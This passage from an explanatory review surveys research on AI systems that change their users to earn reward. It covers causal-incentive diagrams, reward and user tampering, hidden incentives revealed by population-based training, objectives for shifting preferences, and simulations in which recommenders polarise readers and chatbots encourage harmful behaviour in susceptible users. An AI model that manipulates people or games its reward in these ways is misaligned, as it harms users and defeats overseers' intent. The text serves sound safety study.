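The path through θ₂ reaches R₂ but not R₁, since R₁ depends only on the first two records. If γ is 0, the objective contains only R₁, so the path doesn't reach it. A myopic recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive on what the user will want later, which agrees with its behaviour towards the casual user. The path through θ₂ does reach the reward of the session-length predictor that Carroll and colleagues describe, because that reward depends on S₃ and every later record.

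A system without a control incentive can still change people, as the myopic recommender does when it serves clickbait. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this kind of objection in *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, and supporters of the concept conceded in a reply that a system may influence a variable as a side effect of pursuing something else. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt accept the same limit in their work. Their guarantees are about incentives, so users are safe only if unintended effects on them are unlikely to be bad.

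### What a path does not establish

The test is better at ruling out incentives than at confirming them. No choice of numbers can produce a control incentive without a path, but a path means only that some choice of numbers can. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which proves that a formal notion of intention shares the same graphical conditions, shows how to construct such a case by making the reward depend entirely on X and X depend only on the decision. Real users may not resemble that construction. Everitt and colleagues therefore hold that a diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental goal but never its presence. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that the incentive is "clearly present" on θ, which is more than the diagram can establish, although they later describe the path as a prerequisite.

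The diagram also doesn't show how large an incentive is. The casual user's diagram is the same whether hook content converts him at the first showing or at the hundredth on average, and whether γ is 0.5 or 0.99, but those numbers determine whether creating the habit increases the expected discounted reward. The diagram would also be the same if the feed broadened people's tastes, or if every change it caused made them click less.

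The path through θ₂ exists because Kasirzadeh and Evans drew an arrow from A₁ to θ₂. Whether recommendations change people enough for that arrow to matter is an empirical question. The diagram shows that, given the arrow, any recommender trained on later clicks is exposed to the problem, whatever algorithm it uses.

### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans base two definitions on the path. User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect at least one of θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, …. Besides the path, an instrumental goal requires that the system can cause the change and that the change raises its expected reward.

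The second definition concerns what a particular system has learned. Let π be its policy, and let π′ be the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. The system *exploits* user tampering if π and π′ make different recommendations in at least one state.

Tampering can be learnable without the recommender exploiting it. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that training can fail to find the better policy. The example of the casual user shows that even a perfectly trained recommender may not exploit tampering. With p = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the recommender can cause a habit that would raise the expected reward, so tampering is learnable. But the best policy still shows the user matched content, as it would if habits never formed. With p = 0.1, the best policy shows the user hook content, while π′ would show matched content, so a recommender that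 learns the best policy exploits tampering.

The definition of exploitation awkwardly includes some policies that avoid changing users. For example, when the clickbait user has a discount factor above 0.4, a well-trained recommender shows her news, because clickbait would reduce her trust and her later clicks. If clickbait did no damage, the same training would produce a policy of showing clickbait. Because the two policies differ, the recommender counts as exploiting user tampering, even though it has learned to avoid disillusioning her. The definition identifies policies that take their effects on users into account, without distinguishing those that change people from those that avoid doing so.

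It is also hard to apply outside a simulation. A researcher can stop simulated users' preferences from responding to what they see, but nobody can retrain a real platform's recommender on a population like that.

### Tampering with transitions, not with the reward function

A feed that changes people to get more clicks looks like a case of reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent on a grid that is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area. Its reward function at first wrongly rewards rocks, and visiting the user corrects the error. Two tiles on the grid switch the rewards for rocks and for diamonds between −1 and +1. The agent gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and delivering both rocks and diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say that social media algorithms are already tampering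 with their reward process if they alter users' emotions to get more likes and their intended task is to serve useful content.

Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree, and class user tampering as transition tampering. On a platform that rewards clicks, the reward function is a fixed rule, under which a click earns 1 both before and after the user changes. The change is in how likely the user is to click, which the transition function describes because the user is part of the environment.

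Whether influencing a user counts as tampering with the reward function depends partly on how one describes the system. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary Markov decision process doesn't distinguish such tampering from other changes to the environment, because someone first has to decide which part of the environment counts as the reward function. In Carroll and colleagues' model, each cognitive state has its own reward function, so changing the person changes the reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans's description fits a recommender trained on clicks better, and the choice of description matters in practice.

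One remedy for reward tampering is to have the agent evaluate possible futures with its current reward function. The agent on the grid then gains nothing by stepping on the tiles. The remedy doesn't help with a recommender, because the rule "a click earns 1" never changes, so using the current reward function leaves the path A₁ → θ₂ → S₃ → R₂ intact.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue more generally that three agent designs from the work on reward tampering cannot be applied to recommender systems.

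| Agent | How it avoids reward tampering |
|---|---|
| Time-inconsistency-considering | It evaluates the future by its present reward function, and allows for the fact that later reward functions will guide its later actions. |
| Direct learning | It treats what users tell it as evidence about a fixed, intended reward function. |
| Counterfactual | It uses the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. |

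All three designs assume that the hidden parameters have no effect on the next state. In the recommendation diagram, this requires deleting the arrow from θ₁ to S₂, which represents people clicking on what interests them. A designer could meet this condition only by keeping the success of past recommendations out of the state, but then the system could not connect its recommendations with later rewards. Direct learning has another problem, because it looks for an intended target that the agent's actions cannot change, and a user's preferences change in response to the feed.

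A fourth design, the time-inconsistency-ignoring agent, doesn't need that assumption. It makes each choice as though its present reward function would also govern its later actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this design could in principle be applied to recommendation if the platform rewarded the engagement predicted by an explicit model of the user's preferences instead of her actual clicks. The substitution is essential because Everitt and colleagues' proof for this agent still requires that the reward parameters have no direct effect on the state, and θ does affect the state. Real clicks would carry the user's changed preferences back into the reward, even if the designer had fixed the rule for counting them. However, a fixed preference model goes out of date when a user takes up a new interest of her own accord.

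### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Whether an algorithm will find an incentive depends on how it learns, which the diagram doesn't show. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study cases in which a learning system changes the distribution of its own inputs, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. A recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks can raise its score by getting better at prediction or by changing its users so they are easier to predict.

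| An incentive for some behaviour is | if | Otherwise it is |
|---|---|---|
| present | the behaviour would improve the system's performance | absent |
| revealed | the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training | hidden |
| pursued | the system actually behaves that way | eschewed |

Their example is driving users away. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender has an incentive to lose the difficult ones, because that raises its accuracy. A myopic algorithm may hide this incentive, because its training ignores which users come back. An outer round of training can reveal it again. In population-based training, several copies of a system learn in parallel, and copies of the best performers periodically replace the worst. A copy that happened to drive away its difficult users would score well and spread. Even then,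 the system may not act on the incentive. It may be too hard to predict which recommendations will make people leave, or changing the interests of those who stay may raise accuracy more.

This example also shows that the result of the path test depends on which nodes the diagram includes. θ describes what one user wants, so the test cannot detect a change in who uses the platform unless the diagram has a separate node for it.

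Kasirzadeh and Evans's "learnable" corresponds roughly to "present", and their "exploited" to "pursued". They have no term for the stage in between, which matters most for myopic systems. If the utility node contains only the immediate clicks that the algorithm trains on, no path runs through later preferences and the incentive is absent. If the node contains a month's engagement, which is what the platform cares about, the path exists and myopic training only hides the incentive. A company could reveal the incentive without changing the training code if it trained several myopic recommenders, compared them over some months and kept the one with the most engagement. Krueger and colleagues warn about this kind of change, which looks harmless to engineers who don't know that their training method was hiding an incentive.

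It is hard to tell from a system's behaviour which stage it has reached. A recommender that leaves its users unchanged may have a hidden incentive, or it may have a revealed one that it failed to pursue because it lacked capacity, data or luck. Krueger and colleagues therefore built test environments simple enough that they could be confident a system would pursue any incentive its training revealed.

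## Theory: which of a user's changing preferences should count

A causal diagram can show that a recommender might gain by changing a user, but not whether the change would be bad for her. One response is to replace clicks with a measure closer to what people want, such as reported satisfaction. This would help with clickbait that people open and regret, but not when the recommendations also change the person who reports the satisfaction.

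Carroll and colleagues give the example of a woman with health problems who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries raises that satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. So the assistant soothes her and later helps her order fast food. She ends up truly satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified. A designer who wants to satisfy the user still has to decide whether her earlier or later preferences should count.

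### When no policy suits every version of the user

Suppose a user in cognitive state θ rates every step, including steps at which she would actually be in another state. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of those ratings. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the user could reach.

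Bob and the conspiracy theories are such a case. With the ratings given earlier, ten steps come to the following totals.

| Who rates all ten steps | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +100 | −1,000 |
| Influenced Bob | −1,000 | +1,000 |

A person's preferences can change how they rate outcomes without making it ambiguous what the system should do. In the earlier example, the person rates everything higher once changed, but both versions of the person prefer that the system do nothing, so one policy suits both.

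The personal-trainer example has exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want the nudge while she is tired, but once energised, she wants nudges even for times when she is tired. Many people would follow the original Bob's preferences but the changed Diana's. An objective that uses only the states, actions, transitions and ratings must treat the two cases alike, so if both intuitions are right, every such objective is wrong about one of the cases.

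Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller model could distinguish the conspiracy-theory case from the exercise case by including the relevant differences between them. They doubt that anyone could collect and encode all this information in practice, especially for a social-media feed, which may affect a person's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

### Eight candidate objectives

R(θ, t) is the rating that the user in cognitive state θ gives to step t, and Σ is the sum over all H steps. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

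| Objective | What the policy must do |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maximise E[ Σ R(θₜ, t) ], where the user rates each step as she is at that step |
| Final reward | Maximise E[ Σ R(θ_H, t) ], where the user as she ends up rates every step |
| Initial reward | Maximise E[ Σ R(θ₀, t) ], where the user as she began rates every step |
| Privileged reward | Maximise E[ Σ R(θ*, t) ], where the designer picks one state to rate every step |
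| Natural-shifts reward | Maximise the expected total of ratings by the versions that would have existed without the system, weighted by their probability at each step |
| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise real-time reward, using only policies that leave the natural course of the user's cognitive states unchanged |
| Myopic reward | Maximise E[ R(θₜ, t) ] for the present step alone |
| ParetoUD | Be at least as good as inaction for every reachable version, and leave no further improvement that all versions would accept |

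The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. But optimizing real-time reward over a horizon of more than two steps leads the system to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Final reward relies on the user's hindsight, on the theory that people's judgements improve with time. That theory fails if the system has influenced those later judgements. Under real-time reward, a system with a horizon of one step leaves Bob alone. Under final reward, even that system influences him, because influenced Bob looks back and rates the first showing at +100, while natural Bob rates inaction at only +10. The total leaves out natural Bob's objections. Carroll and colleagues see a similar incentive in training chatbots on the ratings that people give after reading an answer, since flattering people or withholding information from them can improve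 those ratings.

Initial reward seems to avoid this problem, because a system that ignores every later change in the user's judgement has no apparent incentive to cause one. A platform could approximate this objective by learning a model of a user's preferences and then freezing it, much like the predicted-engagement design that Kasirzadeh and Evans considered. A system that starts with natural Bob's ratings does not influence him.

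If the system starts with influenced Bob's ratings, however, it shows him conspiracies forever. If he happens to lose interest, the system will try to restore it, against his present wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Their more everyday example is a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and so encourages patterns he would otherwise have come to question. Updating the model periodically may not help, because a person the system has kept in one state may report the same preferences again.

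Privileged reward lets designers choose a better standard than the user's preferences on day one. They might use her considered judgement instead of her impulses, or the preferences she would have if she were calm and fully informed. The objective works if they choose well, but to choose, they must already make the judgement about Bob and Diana that the formula was supposed to provide. They also can't collect video ratings from an ideally informed version of the user.

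### The reluctant poet

Initial reward has a less obvious defect, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition. His AI assistant could motivate him to, but he would dislike life as a poet.

A system that serves Derek's initial preferences encourages him to write, because he starts out ambitious and rates being a poet highly. The encouragement turns him into someone who hates being a poet, but the system keeps encouraging him because only his initial preferences count. Derek's real-time rating of this life is −10 a step, or −1,000 over a hundred steps. The objective was meant to remove any reason to change his preferences, but the best policy still changes them, because the life he initially wanted comes with different preferences.

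In another of the paper's examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. If the system makes him anxious about dehydration, he raises his target to three and drinks two. This outcome rates a perfect 0 by his original standards, up from −1, but −5 by the standards he holds once he is anxious.

One might defend the assistant in Derek's case, because he wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy, and a good friend might take that ambition seriously. Carroll and colleagues label the outcome undesirable, but say that such labels are their own judgements and that readers may disagree. The defence is weaker once Derek has tried poetry and wants to stop, since a good friend would not then use what he said years ago as a reason to keep pushing him.

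A version of this problem arises in recommendation. In the earlier clickbait example, the user clicks clickbait more often than news while she is still trusting. If we always measure what she wants by those first responses, the best policy is to show clickbait at every step, even after she becomes disillusioned.

### Attempts to leave influence out

Unlike initial reward, natural-shifts reward allows for changes in people's preferences, because it uses the judgements they would have reached without the system. Bob would still have disliked conspiracy theories, so the system doesn't show him any. Derek would have kept his ambition without ever testing it, so the system pushes him into poetry as before.

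The natural course may also be a poor guide. Suppose instead that Bob had some chance w of being a conspiracy theorist at a given step even without the system. Under the objective, showing him conspiracies is then worth −100(1−w) + 100w, and doing nothing is worth 10(1−w) − 100w. Showing them scores higher once w exceeds 110/310, or about 35%. The system would then show them even if Bob still disliked them, because the weights come from the preferences he might have had without the system rather than the ones he has.

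Constrained real-time reward forbids influencing the user. Among policies that leave her development exactly as it would have been without the system, it picks the one she enjoys most as she goes along. This protects both Bob and Derek. But a system bound by this rule couldn't teach anyone to enjoy a difficult kind of music, and in most of the paper's examples the rule permits only inaction.

Myopic reward excludes future rewards from the objective, with the limits already described. A recommender trained this way has no incentive to influence natural Bob, but it keeps showing conspiracy theories to influenced Bob because he now likes them.

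The objectives disagree about Bob and Derek as follows, when Bob starts in his natural state and Derek starts out ambitious.

| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | shows conspiracies | leaves him alone |
| Final | shows conspiracies | encourages poetry until the last step, then stops |
| Initial | leaves him alone | encourages poetry |
| Privileged | depends on which Bob the designer picks | depends on which Derek the designer picks |
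| Natural-shifts | leaves him alone | encourages poetry |
| Constrained real-time | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
| Myopic | leaves him alone | encourages poetry |
| ParetoUD | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |

Real-time and initial reward fail in opposite cases. A platform that replaced live clicks with a frozen preference model would be switching from real-time to initial reward, which protects Bob but not Derek. The only objectives in the table that protect both men, whichever version a designer might favour, do so by having the system do nothing.

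### A veto for every version

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to permit good influence without first defining it. A policy π is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total when the user in state θ rates every step, and π_noop is inaction. Every version of the user must find the system at least as good as its absence. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD accepts any that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

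This criterion can permit substantial influence. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the would-be cook and Taylor the would-be teacher disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is worst. The criterion therefore allows the system to persuade Taylor to take up either career, but gives no reason to prefer one. It also doesn't require different versions' ratings to share a scale, because it never adds them together.

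In Bob's case, the criterion permits only inaction. Natural Bob rates each showing of conspiracies 110 below inaction, so he vetoes it. Every version of Bob that the system could bring about has a veto, even if the system never brings that version about. Suppose natural Bob would welcome fact-checks in his feed and influenced Bob would hate them. The criterion then forbids the fact-checks, even if Bob never becomes a conspiracy theorist. The more ways a system can change a user, the more hypothetical versions of that user can veto its actions.

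Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, so the criterion would often recommend it. The first claim is not quite right. Inaction always passes the comparison with itself, but it fails the efficiency requirement in Taylor's case because every version of Taylor prefers either career to inaction. The practical worry is still a good one, because when a feed can affect someone's politics, hobbies and friendships, there will seldom be a policy other than inaction that all her possible selves would accept. For a feed, inaction also means showing some default ranking, which would then need no one's consent.

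Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive optimum when preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic that an AI system might still reach acceptable compromises. People generally do an acceptable job of helping friends, children and students whose preferences are changing, without any theory of which self's preferences should count. Societies likewise hold elections despite proofs that no method of combining votes has every desirable property.

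This is a reasonable reply to the mathematics, since each counterexample shows only that an objective fails in some case. It is less reassuring about recommenders. A teacher can ask a student what she wants and notice when she is unhappy, and the student can argue back, whereas a recommender mostly has only a user's clicks to learn from. The paper also notes that companies build recommenders under economic pressures that often conflict with users' wellbeing.

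### Which changes are legitimate

If some influence is acceptable, designers need a way to recognise it. This seems easiest when a user is learning about her own tastes. If a listener discovers that she loved jazz all along, a designer can aim for the preferences she would have with full information. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that this approach doesn't cover genuine value change. People's values also change through drift, deliberate choice or personal transformation, and the new values need not be better informed or more rational than the old ones. To avoid undesirable shifts, designers then have to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) also separates preference change in general from permissible change and from outright manipulation, and calls for a new field,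 "Preference Science", to study how AI systems change what people want.

Philosophers have proposed tests for nudges, a related problem in which an institution steers people's choices. As Carroll and colleagues describe the debate, Paul and Sunstein count a nudge as legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. The fast food case would pass this test, and so would Bob's. Pettigrew objects that an illegitimate nudge may have produced the favourable judgement, and suggests that the person should approve both before and after. Bob's case would fail this second test because natural Bob does not approve.

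Diana seems to fail the stricter test too, but Pettigrew asks for a person's overall judgement, which gives some weight to how she sees things at other times. When she is tired, Diana may hate the nudge but still agree, on reflection, that she will be glad of it. This distinguishes her from Bob more sensibly than any of the objectives in the table. But it requires knowing how much weight each person gives to her views at other times, which clicks don't reveal.

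A more direct approach is to ask people what they want to want. Franklin and colleagues stress the importance of these meta-preferences, and of people's preferences about how their preferences change. Maria may enjoy her true-crime series but wish she didn't crave the next episode. In Carroll and colleagues' model, users can express such wishes only indirectly, by rating the system's actions. They suggest letting users rate the change from one set of preferences to another.

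Meta-preferences can change as well, so using them as the standard risks a regress. According to Carroll and colleagues, the economist David George answers that most changes affect only first-order preferences, and that higher-order ones can still serve as a standard if they don't change along with them. That seems right for snacks and cigarettes but less safe for politics, where someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy may also come to value being the sort of person who sees through official accounts.

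A rule against all influence would also block useful changes. People use educational software and therapy chatbots in order to change. Kanwal and Tran add that schools deliberately cultivate fairness and self-control, and that public health campaigns try to weaken the desire to smoke. They also cite feminist and critical race scholars, who argue that unequal power shapes what people want from work and what risks they accept. On that view, leaving preferences as they are may preserve an earlier injustice. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' educational preferences could rest on mistaken ideas about learning, and changed when someone corrected those ideas.

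### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran therefore propose to limit influence without banning it. Their limit compares the user's expected preferences under the system's policy π with her expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀] )

Here d is some measure of distance. The system may pursue its estimate of the user's wellbeing only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step

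B is a budget for total influence, and the authors describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change.

In the earlier example, each showing of hook content turns a casual user into a habitual one with probability 0.1. Let θ be 1 for a habitual user and 0 for a casual one, and let the baseline be matched content, which never creates the habit. The gap Δ is 0.10, 0.19, 0.27 and 0.34 after one, two, three and four showings, so a limit of δ_max = 0.3 allows at most three. Because the habit is permanent, the gap then stays at 0.27 and is added to the total at every later step, even if the system never shows hook content again. The total exceeds a budget of B = 1 at the fifth step.

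The budget is thus much stricter about lasting changes than about brief ones. This is desirable for compulsive habits but a problem for education, which aims to produce lasting change. As written, the per-step limit caps the distance from the baseline at each moment, so a system could still use the whole allowance in one sudden jump. Limiting the speed of change would require comparing each step with the next.

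Δ can also miss influence because it compares averages. If θ is a position on a political scale, a policy that is equally likely to push a moderate user to either extreme leaves her expected position unchanged, so Δ is zero. The change would count as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which compares the full range of possible developments.

The budget is one of several constraints. Kanwal and Tran would also forbid a system from increasing the expected factual error in beliefs that shape a person's preferences. If the conspiracy theories are false, this protects Bob and still lets Diana's trainer nudge her. The rule doesn't cover moral disagreements, and someone has to judge whether a disagreement is factual or moral.

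Someone also has to set B, δ_max, the distance measure and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran treat these as open choices that involve value judgements, and do not say who should make them. The baseline matters most. They suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, and warn that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where a person's existing course involves addiction or violence. A video platform has no obvious equivalent of the tutor. A platform that chose its own baseline might pick last year's feed, which would renew the budget with every annual update, however far users had already moved.

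A regulator would have less commercial interest than the platform in a generous limit, but it would be deciding how far a private company may move citizens' opinions, and from what baseline. Users could set their own limits, which respects their autonomy better than either alternative. The platform would then need a rule for what to do when a user asks for a larger limit after the feed has changed their preferences.

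## Simulations: learning systems that change their users

The theory so far concerns the best policy for a given objective, but it doesn't establish whether ordinary training finds that policy. Testing this on real people would raise ethical problems, so most researchers have used simulated users. The experimenter writes the rule for how these users change, which lets her trace any change in their clicks to the recommendations that caused it. But the rule also assumes that recommendations change people in a particular way.

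### Polarising readers to get more clicks

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time. Each time, it chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and receives a reward of 1 if the user clicks. Five kinds of user start with the following click probabilities.

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
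| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The recommender has no access to these numbers. For each source, its state records how many articles it has recommended and how many of those the user clicked, six counts in all. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end of the episode counts almost as much as one at the start.

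Users change according to one rule. Whenever a right-wing user gets a left-wing article, whether or not she clicks it, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking right-wing articles by a random factor that is greater than 1 on average. Left-wing users respond to right-wing articles in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans capped the probabilities at 0.75 because they thought it unrealistic for anyone to click every article from their own side. The rule doesn't apply to the centrist, who has no opposing side.

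Some arithmetic shows why the recommender benefits from planning ahead under this rule. Suppose the factor is always 1.1, the other click probabilities stay fixed, and the recommender already knows the user is the strong left user. It shows her some right-wing articles first, then left-wing articles for the rest of the episode.

| Right-wing articles shown first | Her later probability of clicking left-wing articles | Expected clicks over 30 articles |
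|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 14.7 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 16.0 |

Seven right-wing articles is the best number, because any more would lose clicks without raising the capped probability. The factor of 1.1 is invented for the example, but one right-wing article at the start increases total clicks as long as it multiplies her later click probability by more than about 1.026.

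Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with tabular Q-learning, which stores a separate value for every combination of state and action instead of estimating the values with a neural network. They chose it because it provably converges on the optimal policy, whereas a neural network might settle on a good, harmless policy even when a manipulative one would earn more reward. The proof doesn't strictly apply here, because it requires the state to contain everything relevant to what happens next, and the six counts leave out the order of the clicks and the user's hidden probabilities.

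They then ran the trained policy for 10,000 episodes with each user. With both left-wing users, it followed the same sequence.

- In roughly the first quarter of the episode, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles. The user's responses revealed what kind of user she was.
- In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked.
- In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which she now clicked more often than at the start.

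The sequence was reversed for right-wing users. The centrist's recommendations are evidence that the opposing articles in the second quarter weren't just a way of learning more about users. Opposing articles don't change her, and her recommendations stayed close to her initial preferences.

The same three phases appeared with four users who were not in the training population, including an extremely left-wing one. Retraining the recommender several times produced nearly the same policy each time.

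A crude alternative earned similar total reward. It picked sources at random for the first ten articles, then always recommended from the source with the highest click rate so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept converging on systematic polarisation even though this policy did about as well without it.

However, the crude policy polarises people too. On average, more than three of its ten random articles come from the opposing side. With a factor of 1.1, three such articles would raise the strong left user's click probability from 0.4 to 0.53, which would increase the policy's clicks for the rest of the episode. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many of either policy's clicks come from polarisation. A cleaner test would train the same algorithm with the polarisation rule switched off, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's own definition of exploiting user tampering calls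 for.

The assumed rule matters more than the choice of baseline. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it on research showing that large volumes of opposing content can often make people more polarised. In the simulation, a single article is enough to have an immediate effect, and opposing articles never persuade anyone. If right-wing articles made left-wing users slightly more open to right-wing views, the same algorithm would have no reason to use them to polarise those users. Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that the rule is greatly simplified. They wanted to test whether a standard algorithm would find an opportunity to tamper if one existed, and it did.

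### How selection can make a myopic learner act for the future

Unsurprisingly, a recommender with a discount factor of 0.999 gives up clicks now for more clicks later. Krueger and colleagues studied a less obvious case, in which each learner is trained only on its immediate results. They used population-based training on these learners, the method from their example of driving users away. Each learner trains in its own copy of the environment for a fixed number of steps, called the interval. An outer loop then replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies the learners' settings, such as how fast they learn.

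By the time the outer loop measures a learner's performance, the learner may already be benefiting from earlier behaviour that made its task easier. The outer loop copies the learned parameters that produced this behaviour as well as the settings, so far-sighted behaviour can spread through the population even though no individual learner is optimising for it.

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests for this. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected error at that step. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step and therefore perfectly predictable. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected error and removes σ², the first number's usual variance, from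 the next step's expected error. This reduces the total expected error whenever σ² is greater than 0.25, but a learner that considers only its present error should never do it.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action. The reward at each step is as follows.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

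Defecting always gains 0.5 immediately and loses 1 at the next step. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation is worthwhile for any discount factor γ above 0.5, but Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the agent should defect. Cooperation is the undesired behaviour here. It represents giving up reward now to change later conditions, as a recommender does when it shows hook content to a casual user.

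The standard learners almost never made the sacrifice in either test without an outer loop, but they often did with population-based training and a large population. Shorter intervals made the sacrifice more common because they gave the outer loop more chances to select. Larger populations also made it more common because they were more likely to include a learner that acted far-sightedly by chance.

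The far-sighted behaviour persisted even with an interval of one step, when the outer loop measured only one reward. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five cooperating agents, one of which starts to defect. They describe the first two steps, and the rest of this table follows from the rewards.

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | What the outer loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
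| 1 | defects, 0.5 | cooperates, 0 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 1 onto agent 2 |
| 2 | defects, −0.5 | defects, 0.5 | cooperate, 0 | copies agent 2 onto agent 1 |
| 3 | defects, −0.5 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator onto agent 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator onto agent 1 |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −0.5 | cooperate, 0 | copies a cooperator onto agent 2 |

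A defector gets a high reward for one step, but its defection then lowers its own later reward. By the end of step 5, the outer loop has replaced both defectors. An agent that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, so selecting on present reward also selects for agents that cooperated in the past.

Krueger and colleagues separated this correlation from the effect of a longer time scale. They replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to maximise total reward over the interval. Agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. The problem can therefore occur without population-based training, and any sufficiently powerful outer loop that measures results over time might cause it.

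Correlation can mislead a myopic learner even without an outer loop. In another experiment, a Q-learning agent with γ = 0 kept one average reward for defecting and one for cooperating, regardless of its previous action. It chose the action with the higher average but explored 10% of the time. Defection earns −0.5 for an agent that mostly defects, and cooperation earns 0 for one that mostly cooperates, so cooperation can look as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent ended up cooperating most of the time, and this persisted in much longer runs. But this happened only when the researchers gave the agent a made-up record of having defected after a defection and started it in the cooperative state. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

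### A news feed that changes its audience

The same selection effect appeared when Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender's task is to predict which article the visitor will click, and it puts one type of article in the top position. Its choice has two effects on users of the visitor's type.

- Their loyalty to the site rises in proportion to their interest in the top article, so types who see what they like visit more often.
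- Their interest in the top article's topic rises slightly, whatever the topic. The simulation then rescales their interests, so the other topics lose ground.

Attracting predictable users or narrowing people's interests would therefore make the recommender more accurate. But the recommender is a small neural network trained only on whether each prediction was right, so its own training doesn't reward either effect. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders. They compared training with and without an outer loop that copied the most accurate recommenders every ten steps.

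Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the user base and the users' interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the entire audience.

The simulated users respond to whatever they see, so the audience changed even without selection, and the effect of selection has to be measured against that change. At low accuracy, recommenders trained with selection changed their users less than those trained without it. They changed users more only when their accuracy exceeded 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good at its task before selection can favour influence. This fits the earlier distinction between an incentive that training reveals and one that a system pursues.

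Krueger and colleagues call the environment extremely crude, and the result depends on its settings. The pattern held as long as users' loyalty changed faster than their interests and the site started with a roughly even mix of users. In the main experiment, the rate for loyalty was ten times the rate for interests, although the two rates are not directly comparable.

### Language models that target susceptible users

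In both the polarisation experiment and the news simulation, a recommender picks from a few types of article, whereas a chatbot can write something different for each user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a company trains a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used another language model to play the users. In each round, they trained the chatbot to produce more replies like those in its highest-rated conversations and fewer like those in its lowest-rated ones.

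In the experiment most relevant here, simulated users discuss a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence with the chatbot as they might with a therapist. Some users, whom the researchers called "gameable", give good ratings when the chatbot encourages the harmful behaviour, while others reward sound advice. Each user has a short profile, which describes gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as people who make independent decisions.

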